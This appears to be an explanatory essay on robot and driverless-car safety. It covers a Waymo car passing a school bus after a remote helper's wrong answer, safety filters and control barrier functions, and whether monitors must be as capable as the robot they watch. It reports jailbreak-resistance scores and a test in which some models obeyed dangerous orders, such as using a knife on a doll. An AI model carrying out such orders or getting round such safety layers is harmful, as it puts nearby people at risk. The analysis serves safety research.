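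Even an honest speaker can exceed their authority. Briggs, Williams and colleagues suggest that if the builder had specifically asked for a plank from the fence next door, the robot could have taken this to imply consent. But the builder may never have asked permission from the neighbour, who owns the fence.

The distinction between supervisors and administrators suits a laboratory better than a home. The woman lives there, her daughter may have bought the robot, and a care company may maintain it. In a hospital, a patient can normally refuse a tablet her doctor prescribed, but she can't order a double dose. No single ranking of people covers both cases, because authority depends on the order as well as who gives it.

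Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams (2022) argue in *Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications* that a robot must determine whether the speaker is authorised and give its reasons if it refuses. A visitor who claims to be a doctor may be lying. For dangerous orders, a staff badge or a code is therefore better evidence than a confident voice, though people can steal badges and share codes.

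One workable arrangement is to let anyone stop the robot but allow only a few named people to authorize dangerous actions. A prankster could then interrupt the robot's work but not send it away from a sleeping patient. "Stop" would need a careful definition, because a robot holding a patient upright must keep holding her.

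## A driverless taxi given a wrong answer by its human helper

A robot that takes advice about dangerous actions only from a few authorised people can still act on their mistakes. Driverless taxis already work roughly this way, because they can request help from their operators' trained staff. On 12 January 2026, one of these workers gave a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, a wrong answer about a school bus, and the car drove off.

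### Six vehicles and a school bus

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs the incident from video. At about 7:55 a.m., in clear weather and daylight, a westbound bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both its stop arms, the hinged stop signs on the driver's side, were out. The road had no central divider. Texas law required oncoming vehicles to stop, and an empty Waymo car was the first to do so.

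Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth vehicle passed in the lane to its right. The worker replied "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the vehicle behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none of them hit anyone.

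The car had behaved better than the drivers around it until the answer arrived. The NTSB's preliminary report does not explain why the worker said no, or give the car's confidence that the signals were active.

### What the helper does and what the car decides

*Remote assistance* is information or advice that a person elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle. In remote driving, by contrast, that person steers and brakes. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) explains that a worker can watch live video from the car's outside cameras, rewind it, and see a 3D picture of what the car has detected. The car might send a question, such as which lane a row of traffic cones closes, and in the hardest cases the worker can suggest a path. According to the NTSB, a worker in Novi called 911 after the Santa Monica collision and later gave the car directions to the kerb.

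The car's software steers, brakes and decides when to move. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 workers are on duty at any time for some 3,000 vehicles, and they respond only when a car sends a request. Nobody follows each car's journey, so a worker has to understand an unfamiliar street within seconds.

The companies say that letting the car make the final decision protects against bad advice. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told Senator Edward Markey that Aurora's driverless trucks act on a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, wrote to Markey that the company's cars can reject advice and are built to refuse unsafe paths. All seven companies that Markey questioned gave similar assurances, but *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by his office, argues that the Austin incident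 casts doubt on them.

The assurance may be accurate, but it doesn't address the problem. A car can check a suggested path for people and obstacles, and the path past the bus may well have been clear at that moment. The danger was that a child might be about to cross, which is what the stop arm meant. The worker's "No" also changed the car's information about the bus rather than suggesting a path, so the car had no suggestion to reject. Weld and Etzioni's planner would fail in the same way if somebody gave it a false description of the world.

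Markey's office also asks whether the worker lacked a US driving licence or saw outdated video. Neither seems likely to explain the mistake. About half of Waymo's remote workers are in the Philippines and hold local licences, but this one was in Michigan. Waymo says the typical one-way delay to its American centres is 150 milliseconds, which is far shorter than the time a school bus keeps its stop arm out while children board.

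### The recall and what it left open

Waymo's cars had been passing stopped school buses for months. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how, in Atlanta on 22 September 2025, a car stopped on a side street beside a bus, then drove around its front, close to students who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. By late November, the Austin school district had documented 19 violations. In one, a car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

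Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) says that in these early cases the cars stopped for the bus but set off again too soon, so poor perception was apparently not the main problem. Waymo had designed the cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how they predicted other road users' intentions, and the software then classified some cars as blocking the bus and moved them to clear the road. An update to intention prediction, the ability that the argument for capability says robots need, had therefore triggered the fault.

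Waymo's fix stopped the cars from putting "don't obstruct the bus" ahead of "stay still while its signals are active". The company installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

In December, Waymo tested its software on the Austin district's own buses, but the violations continued, and by 20 January the district had counted 24 (Ekbatani, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, 2026). Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since the previous May, according to Blad. The NTSB later began investigating another Austin case, from 25 March (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*, 2026).

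The incident on East Oltorf Street suggests one reason why the fix was not enough. The fix removed one justification for driving on past a stopped bus, but the car could still do so because of a remote worker's answer. NHTSA had already raised this possibility in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December. The first question covered the criteria by which the car or a remote worker could decide to proceed past a stopped school bus. Waymo's reply was due on 20 January, eight days after the incident.

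On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency said most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after the software fix was completed on 17 November 2025. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that a query is not a finding and that the total number of incidents is not public.

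"Most" is hard to interpret without dates. The faulty release reached most cars in mid-September, about two months before the fix was complete. If NHTSA kept counting until this November, the period after the fix includes roughly nine months of school. At an unchanged rate, about four-fifths of the incidents would fall in that period, so if only a bare majority did, the fix would have helped considerably. If the agency stopped counting early in 2026, the same share would mean the fix had barely helped.

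Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That is encouraging, particularly for Austin, where cameras on the buses record violations. The lack of citations means less in Atlanta, where someone has to see the violation happen, as Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*.

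Waymo also says its cars do better around school buses than human drivers, but Koopman roughly estimates that the cars break the rules perhaps ten times as often. Human drivers set a low standard anyway. School transport officials estimate from surveys that drivers illegally pass stopped school buses 42 million times a year.

### How much a "no" should count

Suppose the car is 90% sure that the signals are active, and the helper answers such questions correctly 95% of the time, whether the signals are on or off. Both numbers are invented. In 1,000 stops like this, the signals are active 900 times, and the helper wrongly says no in 45 of them. They are off 100 times, and the helper correctly says no in 95. That makes 140 noes, of which 45 are wrong:

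P(active | "no") = (0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.045 / 0.140 = 0.32.

Hearing "no" should make the car much less sure that the signals are active, but the chance that they are would still be about 32%. That risk is too high for anyone to drive past boarding children to save half a minute.

The next table varies both invented numbers. Each entry is the chance that the signals are still active after the helper has said no.

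| Car's estimate before asking | Helper right 95% of the time | Helper right 99% | Helper right 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 32% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 84% | 50% | 9% |

A helper is most useful when the car is unsure whether it's safe to go. If the car is already fairly sure that it's unsafe, even a very reliable helper can't lower the risk enough. To bring the risk from 90% down to one in 1,000, the helper could be wrong only about once in 9,000 answers.

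The table's figures are probably too favourable, because they depend on the car and the helper making mistakes independently. The helper looks through the car's own cameras, so if low sun has washed out the flashing lights, both may miss them, and the helper's "no" then adds little information. A worker's average accuracy may also overstate their reliability on a harder question like this one, because the average includes many easy questions, such as whether a passenger has left rubbish on the seat.

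### An honest mistake

Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the worker was lying. The worker presumably believed that the signals were off, so a perfect lie detector would have classified the answer as sincere. The detector could even have made matters worse if the car's designers had treated sincerity as a reason to trust the answer more.

Waymo has better tools for dealing with workers' mistakes than with their lies. According to McNamara's letter, the company withdraws a worker's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining. This should make workers careful, but it happens too late to protect the bus involved in the mistake. The company also measures how long workers take to answer, which might make them less careful. A worker who has learned that the car can reject bad advice may also check less thoroughly, even though the car asked for help because its software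 was unsure.

### Three ways to keep the car where it was

Waymo should keep improving its cars' perception, since a car that could reliably recognise an extended stop arm would not need to ask about it. Koopman explains that this may be difficult because a stop sign on a bus means something different from one on a post, and software that learns to drive from examples may struggle with rare situations that have their own rules. But better perception would not have prevented the autumn violations, which happened after cars had begun to yield to the bus. It also would not help a car that accepts a human's answer whenever that answer conflicts with its own assessment.

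Designers could instead use conditional trust, having the car combine the helper's answer with its own evidence, as in the calculation. Waymo could do this more easily than a care robot judging a visitor from a handful of past promises, because the company logs every exchange and could work out how often its workers are wrong about school buses. The car's own percentage also has to be realistic. Suppose the signals are active in only 60% of the cases where the software reports 90%. The risk after a "no" is then 7%, which is lower but still far too high. Asking a second worker would cut the original 32% to about 2% if the two made independent mistakes, but both would be looking at the same video and might misread it in the same way.

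The simplest remedy is a rule that a car detecting a stop arm stays put until the arm folds or the bus leaves, whatever the remote helper answers. With the invented numbers, 68 of every 100 "no" answers are correct. If following the rule adds half a minute each time, the car waits 34 minutes unnecessarily over those 100 cases and avoids 32 illegal passes. The rule doesn't require estimating anyone's reliability, and it would also have stopped the cars that left because their software judged that they were in the way.

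It still depends on perception. The NTSB hasn't said whether the car detected the stop arms on East Oltorf Street, and a rule that applies only when the software is certain might not have kept it stopped. The designer should therefore make the rule apply whenever a stop arm is probable. The car would then sometimes wait unnecessarily. If it got stuck beside a parked bus whose arm had jammed, a worker could suggest turning round, or Waymo could send somebody to look.

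In the Cruise accident, by contrast, the car would not have dragged the woman if it had waited for a remote worker's permission to move. Cruise's remote workers could see and hear what the car had failed to work out, while the worker in Austin could see nothing of the bus that the car couldn't. A remote worker should always be able to keep a car stopped, but should be able to release it only when they have information that the car lacks.

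Waymo could also have kept its cars away from school buses until it had shown the fix worked, but it refused the Austin district's request to stop operating at school times. Koopman lists less drastic options, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using the buses' online tracking data to avoid them. Cars that avoided the buses wouldn't have to interpret a stop arm or request human help with it.

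## General-purpose robots with a separate safety system

Engineers can write a rule about stop arms because they know in advance that driverless cars will encounter school buses. But they can't list every situation a household robot will face if its owner may ask it for anything from a cup of tea to a tidy garage. Developers of such robots use foundation models to decide what the robot should do in each case. Some also add a *safety layer*, a separate and simpler system that can slow, stop or override the robot's main controller. In principle, this lets the robot be highly capable while the safety layer limits what it can do.

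### What these robots can do so far

In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) wrote that most robots still repeat a programmed sequence or have an operator steering them. Three months later, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's most capable *vision-language-action model*, a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, one part of the platform analyses the instruction and the video to plan what to do, and another generates the motor commands.

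Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) describes a pilot on working production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid called Apollo 2 moved metal brackets from bins to trays in the order each vehicle needed, with 96% success. The failed 4% of attempts may hold up a production line, but a bracket in the wrong slot doesn't injure anyone. UA.News reports Parada's view that developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in particular settings and a wide range of tasks. If so, a robot with a narrower job can be more reliable at it.

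General-purpose language models can now control robots too. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), nine models wrote code to drive a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practiced each of ten tasks five times, then attempted each task in ten new scenes, keeping only the notes and code it had written. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 runs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. In every navigation run, every model walked the robot to its goal without disturbing a package. But the nine models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. As Laurente-Ticong explains in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, a separate controller kept the robot upright, so the models didn't even have to do that.

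Whole jobs are harder than single tasks. Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* reports on Robots' Last Exam, a test released on 28 November 2026 with 16 complete workflows set in places such as cafés and laboratories. None of the nine models tested completed a workflow with a simulated two-armed robot. When the testers broke the work into separate tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 did best, with 46 out of 80. If every step succeeded that often, an eight-step job would succeed about 1% of the time.

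These weaknesses may not last, so clumsiness can't be relied on to keep a robot harmless for long. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) measures the share of tasks in five benchmarks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time. That share took a year to rise from 17% to 25%, then reached 43% in the next three months. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that language models mostly failed when they drove a robot's joints directly, but did better when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move. By September, GPT-6 Astra could specify exact gripper positions for a robot arm.

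Slowness is a more immediate problem. According to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, GPT-6 Astra paused for seconds at a time to think about its next movement, and it is far too large to run on board a robot. In one experiment that Laurente-Ticong describes, better control software cut the median time a robot needed to stand three bottles upright from 16.6 minutes to four, without changing the model. But if a model thinks for three seconds before each movement, a person walking at 1.6 m/s can cover 4.8 m between when the model's image is taken and when the robot starts to move. Even a model with perfect judgement would need something faster to prevent a collision.

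### Safety that does not depend on the model

Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, makes a broader argument for a separate safety layer. Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, points out that industrial safety standards assumed engineers could map a robot arm's path and put a cage or a laser tripwire around it, but a robot that invents a new plan for each room has no such path. Kitchens and hospital rooms have no equivalent of a street's traffic laws and predictable layout, and no factory test can predict what a model will do with an object it has never encountered. Barez and American colleagues have also used conversation to get a range of AI-controlled robots to produce dangerous plans.

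Barez therefore wants safety layers that "don't depend on the AI being right", such as zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake that can stop the robot when its AI fails. Both work regardless of why an arm is moving towards somebody's face. The arm would stop at the edge of the zone whether the cause was a lie, a software bug or a misread image.

This section applies the argument for limits to the most capable robots. Barez's article begins with a humanoid that ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human world record. Its average speed of about 7 m/s would be very dangerous in a crowd. But the robot followed a track mapped in advance and had a lane to itself, so it didn't need to be good at avoiding people.

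Barez's article is an opinion piece and doesn't explain how to build a zone that a robot arm cannot enter. Control engineers have a standard way to do this, and it works whichever model controls the arm.

### How a safety filter works

A *safety filter* sits between the main controller and the motors. Many times a second, it checks whether the next planned action meets a mathematical condition and changes the action if it doesn't. Engineers set it up in three steps.

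First, they define what counts as safe. Let x be the state of the robot and its surroundings. They choose a function h(x) that is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it isn't. For example, to keep a robot at least 0.5 m from a person, they can use h = d − 0.5, where d is the distance in metres between the robot and the person.

Second, they limit how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −γh.

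The constant γ sets how fast h may fall. When h is large, it may fall quickly, but it must fall more slowly as it approaches zero, and at zero it may not fall at all. A robot that starts in a safe state and always meets this condition stays safe.

Third, if the main controller's planned action, u_plan, would break the condition, the filter replaces it with the closest action that doesn't. This is the action u that minimises |u − u_plan|² while meeting the condition.

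Suppose the robot approaches a person who is standing still. If its speed is v, then d falls at v metres per second and so does h. The condition becomes

v ≤ γ(d − 0.5).

With γ at 1 per second, the cap is 1.0 m/s when the robot is 1.5 m away and 0.2 m/s when it is 0.7 m away. The table shows what happens if the main controller commands a constant 0.8 m/s.

| Distance to the person | h | Highest permitted speed | Speed after the filter |
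|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 1.5 | 1.5 m/s | 0.8 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.0 | 1.0 m/s | 0.8 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.7 m | 0.2 | 0.2 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that always moved at the cap would lose about 63% of its remaining margin each second. Starting from 1.5 m, it would still be 5 cm outside the limit after three seconds, and would never reach it.

The filter removes only as much of the movement as it has to. If an arm 0.7 m from a person is about to move towards them at 0.3 m/s and sideways at 0.4 m/s, the filter cuts the speed towards them to 0.2 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, so the arm can still pass by.

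Engineers call h a *control barrier function*. Sinha and colleagues list it among several established techniques that give strong assurances about physical safety on drones, driverless cars and four-legged robots. All of them require engineers to be able to describe the unsafe physical states.

### When the correction comes too late

The example left out the person's movement. If the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the gap closes at v + 1.6, so the robot's speed may not exceed d − 0.5 − 1.6. At 1.5 m, this gives −0.6 m/s, which means the robot has to back away. If its back is against a kitchen counter, no available action meets the condition, and the filter needs a fallback. The separation distances for factory arms already allow for the possibility that somebody may walk towards the robot.

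A higher γ lets the robot work faster near people but requires harder braking. A robot moving at the cap has to decelerate at γ × v. With γ at 1 per second and a speed of 1 m/s, it brakes at a gentle 1 m/s². With γ at 4 per second, it could approach at 4 m/s from 1.5 m away but would have to brake at 16 m/s², more than one and a half times the acceleration of gravity. If its motors can't do that, the calculation no longer protects people. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) notes that such guarantees depend on an accurate model of the robot, what its sensors can observe, computing the answer in time and what the motors can do.

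They particularly criticize filters that act only at the boundary. Suppose a filter did nothing until an arm moving at 1 m/s was 0.5 m from a person. If the arm then braked at 5 m/s², it would travel 10 cm into the forbidden zone before stopping. An abrupt stop can also startle people or spill what the robot is carrying.

Even a filter that acts earlier can't repair a bad plan. Suppose the main controller keeps trying to reach a cup that is behind someone. The filter slows the arm every time, so the robot hovers in front of the person without ever getting the cup. Pagliarani and colleagues therefore want designers to build safety into the plan, so that the robot would go round the person or ask them to pass the cup. They also recommend that the robot choose an action only if a cautious estimate of its smallest safety margin is positive. If the camera in the example could be wrong by 10 cm,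 the filter should treat a distance of 0.7 m as 0.6 m, which halves the permitted speed to 0.1 m/s.

Pagliarani and colleagues warn that robots designed only to avoid contact may stop or withdraw so often that people can't work with them. A care robot that had to stay 0.5 m from people couldn't help a woman out of her chair. For that job, its designers would have to limit the force of contact instead of keeping the robot at a distance, and be sure that it switched between the two modes at the right time.

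### Hot water over a mug or a hand

The hardest case for Barez's proposal, which Barez also raises, is a kettle that can fill a mug or scald a hand with the same tilt.

Suppose the robot is filling a mug with hot water while a woman holds the handle, her fingers 12 cm from the spout. Another time there is no mug, and a child's hand lies flat on the table 30 cm directly below the spout. Pouring would scald the child but not the woman, even though the child's hand is further away. A minimum distance between hand and spout therefore can't protect the child without also stopping the robot from filling a mug that somebody is holding. A speed limit doesn't help either, because the arm barely moves in either case.

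The emergency brake could make things worse, because if the arm stops with the kettle tilted, the water keeps flowing. At 50 ml a second, half a litre takes ten seconds to run out. Like a balancing humanoid, the arm needs power to reach its safe state, in this case with the kettle upright.

A designer who anticipates the kettle hazard can still write a rule for it. The filter could measure the horizontal distance from the nearest hand to the point below the spout and keep the kettle upright unless that distance is at least 15 cm. The woman would have to let go of her mug while the robot filled it, which is a minor inconvenience. The rule turns a hazard that depends on context into one the filter can check by measuring distance, provided that the safety layer can find hands and can tell that the robot is holding a kettle. With a temperature sensor in the spout, the filter could also let the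 robot rinse somebody's hands with cool water.

Sensors like this can matter more than intelligence. Sinha and colleagues point out that a robot cannot reason about hazards it has no way of sensing. For example, a robot that can't smell can't notice that the milk is off before serving it. An even simpler solution would be to replace the kettle with a hot-water dispenser that works only when a mug is in place. It would be as limited and as hard to misuse as the tablet dispenser.

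### Whether the monitor has to be as clever as the robot

The rule about kettles doesn't cover a blanket on a heater, or two cleaning products that give off poisonous gas when mixed. If a simple monitor blocks everything its designers didn't foresee, the robot can't do the varied work its owner bought it for, but if it allows everything unfamiliar, it doesn't protect anyone from the hazards its designers missed. To block only the dangerous actions, the monitor has to understand what is going on about as broadly as the robot does. Sinha and colleagues describe this as an open challenge and say that automatic guardrails may themselves need to be "safety generalists".

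This objection is convincing for hazards that can be recognized only by understanding the situation, but it overstates how capable the monitor has to be. Checking an action is often easier than performing it. When a robot pours from a kettle, the monitor only has to detect whether a hand is under the spout. It doesn't have to be able to grip the kettle, walk to the table or judge when a mug is full. It can also be designed to stop the robot when in doubt, since an unnecessary stop usually does less harm than a missed hazard.

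A cautious monitor can still burden people with false alarms. Suppose a robot performs 1,000 actions a day, one of which is dangerous, and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the others. It raises about ten false alarms for each dangerous action. A nurse who receives every alarm from 20 such robots would get about 200 false alarms a day and would probably start approving the flagged actions without looking. Sinha and colleagues likewise warn that robots that defer to people too readily can overwhelm them.

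The alternative is to use a powerful AI model as the monitor. According to Infobae, Google DeepMind does this with Gemini 4 Argon, a language model that supervises the robot's decisions. Gemini Robotics 2.5 also has a method for checking the robot's reasoning while it acts. In the company's evaluations, robots completed 33% more tasks safely with obstacles nearby and 43% more with people nearby. It is hard to tell how much danger remains without knowing what share of tasks they completed safely before. If the 43% is a relative increase, robots that had completed 60% of tasks safely would now complete about 86%, but robots that had started at 30% would still fail to complete more than half safely.

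A clever monitor is also likely to share some of the robot's blind spots. Suppose the main controller proposes a dangerous action once in 1,000 actions and the monitor misses one in 100 dangerous actions. If their mistakes were independent, a dangerous action would get through once in 100,000 actions. But if both models used the same camera and learned from similar data, the monitor might miss half of the controller's dangerous actions, and one in 2,000 actions would be dangerous and get through. The remote worker who told a Waymo car that the bus had no active signals was also looking through the car's cameras.

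### Testing whether models recognise the danger

A model can act as a monitor only if it recognises hazards that depend on meaning, and tests of this ability have produced mixed results. Google DeepMind has followed its ASIMOV safety questions with ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a publicly available set of 1,500 prompts that tests whether a robot still refuses a dangerous request when someone disguises it.

Press reports give different scores for the new test. Infobae reports that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of the attempts, compared with 82% for an earlier model, Gemini Robotics ER 2. UA.News, citing Ars Technica, gives 98.8% and 73.5%. They may be reporting different measures. In both reports, the newer model failed less than a twentieth as often as the older one.

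This is a large improvement, but somebody who wants to misuse a robot can keep trying. If each attempt were independent and as likely to succeed as an average prompt in the test, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 39% at the higher score and 70% at the lower one. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that has refused one request may well refuse the next. A designer could also lock the robot after a few refusals, which wouldn't require the model to understand anything more.

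ASIMOV-Jailbreak tests resistance to people who mean harm, but an owner can also ask for something dangerous without realising it. Models have done worse at noticing this on real robots. Origo's *Nyugtalanító kísérlet* (2026) describes RoboHarm, a test by the evaluation company Robocurve. Three models controlled real robot arms in five dangerous scenes, with 20 trials per scene. The orders included putting a metal screwdriver into a toaster, placing a can of compressed air on a hot stove and mixing two liquids labelled as bleach and ammonia. The danger was not always clear from the words alone, so the model also had to consider what was in front of it.

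| Model | Safety refusals in 100 trials |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 |
| MolmoAct2 | 0 |

All 20 of Claude's refusals came from one scene, where the robot had a knife and was ordered to use it on a doll. GPT-6 Astra carried out that order in 17 of 20 trials. That order was the only one with a violent word, so Claude may have been responding to the wording more than to the danger. With only five scenes and one wording for each, Robocurve couldn't separate the two explanations, and it warned against drawing general conclusions. It could test them by using neutral words in the order about the doll and violent words in the order about the toaster.

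MolmoAct2, the Allen Institute for AI's model for robots, never refused the orders, but it often lacked the skill to carry them out. That kept some of the trials harmless. A more dexterous version with the same understanding would be more dangerous, as the robot arm in HazardArena was before its refusal training.

Recognising a hazard doesn't guarantee that a robot will avoid it, either. In a separate experiment by Artificial Analysis, the nine models had to handle a breakable dish. Laurente-Ticong reports that seven of them, including GPT-6.2 Astra, broke it at least once, although they had been told it was fragile. A robot that handles a frail person needs the right intention and a gentle grip, and force limits can make up for a poor grip.

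### A safety system that shares information

Nvidia, which supplies the safety computer in Digit 5, announced a safety system for humanoids at a trade show in Chicago in June 2026. The system interprets sensor data about possible hazards, stops the robot when conditions are unsafe and otherwise lets it keep working. According to Mint, Amit Goel, who heads the company's robotics ecosystem, said that "the safety brain and the functional brain" must communicate often and share much more context.

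Sinha and colleagues warn that when designers divide a robot's control between a planner and a lower-level controller, mismatches between the two can cause dangerous behaviour that neither would produce alone. Suppose the planner sets the arm to carry a kettle 0.8 m to a mug at 0.4 m/s and start pouring after two seconds. A hand comes near, and the safety filter slows the arm to 0.25 m/s. If the planner keeps its original timing, the arm tilts the kettle when the spout is still 30 cm short of the mug and possibly above the hand. The filter would then have helped cause any injury. Reporting the robot's actual position to the planner would prevent the early pour.

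Information from the main controller could also improve the limits. The controller may be able to identify whether the robot has picked up a knife or a sponge, which a distance sensor can't do. If the safety layer increased its margin from 0.5 m to 1 m whenever the robot held a knife, the permitted speed at 1.5 m would fall from 1.0 to 0.5 m/s. With a sponge, the robot could still work at the normal speed.

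The safety layer may repeat the main controller's mistakes, which is what Barez wants to prevent. If the controller wrongly labels the object below the spout as a mug and the safety layer uses that label, the child is no better protected than without a safety layer. It is unclear from Goel's remarks how much the safety layer should rely on such information, and Nvidia, which sells the hardware for both systems, has a commercial interest in combining the two.

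A designer could get most of the benefit by letting reports from the main controller tighten the limits but never loosen them. If the controller mistook a knife for a spoon, the robot would still keep its ordinary margin of 0.5 m. If it mistook a spoon for a knife, the robot would move more slowly than it needed to. Someone who tricked the controller could make the robot more cautious but couldn't loosen its ordinary limits.

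Some useful jobs, such as handing somebody a cup, require looser limits. The safety layer should then check the conditions with its own sensors. For a cup of water, it could confirm that the person is holding out a hand and that the arm is moving slowly, with too little force to hurt them. For a cup of boiling water, it would also need to measure the temperature. If it had no way to do that, the robot could put the cup on the table and back away.
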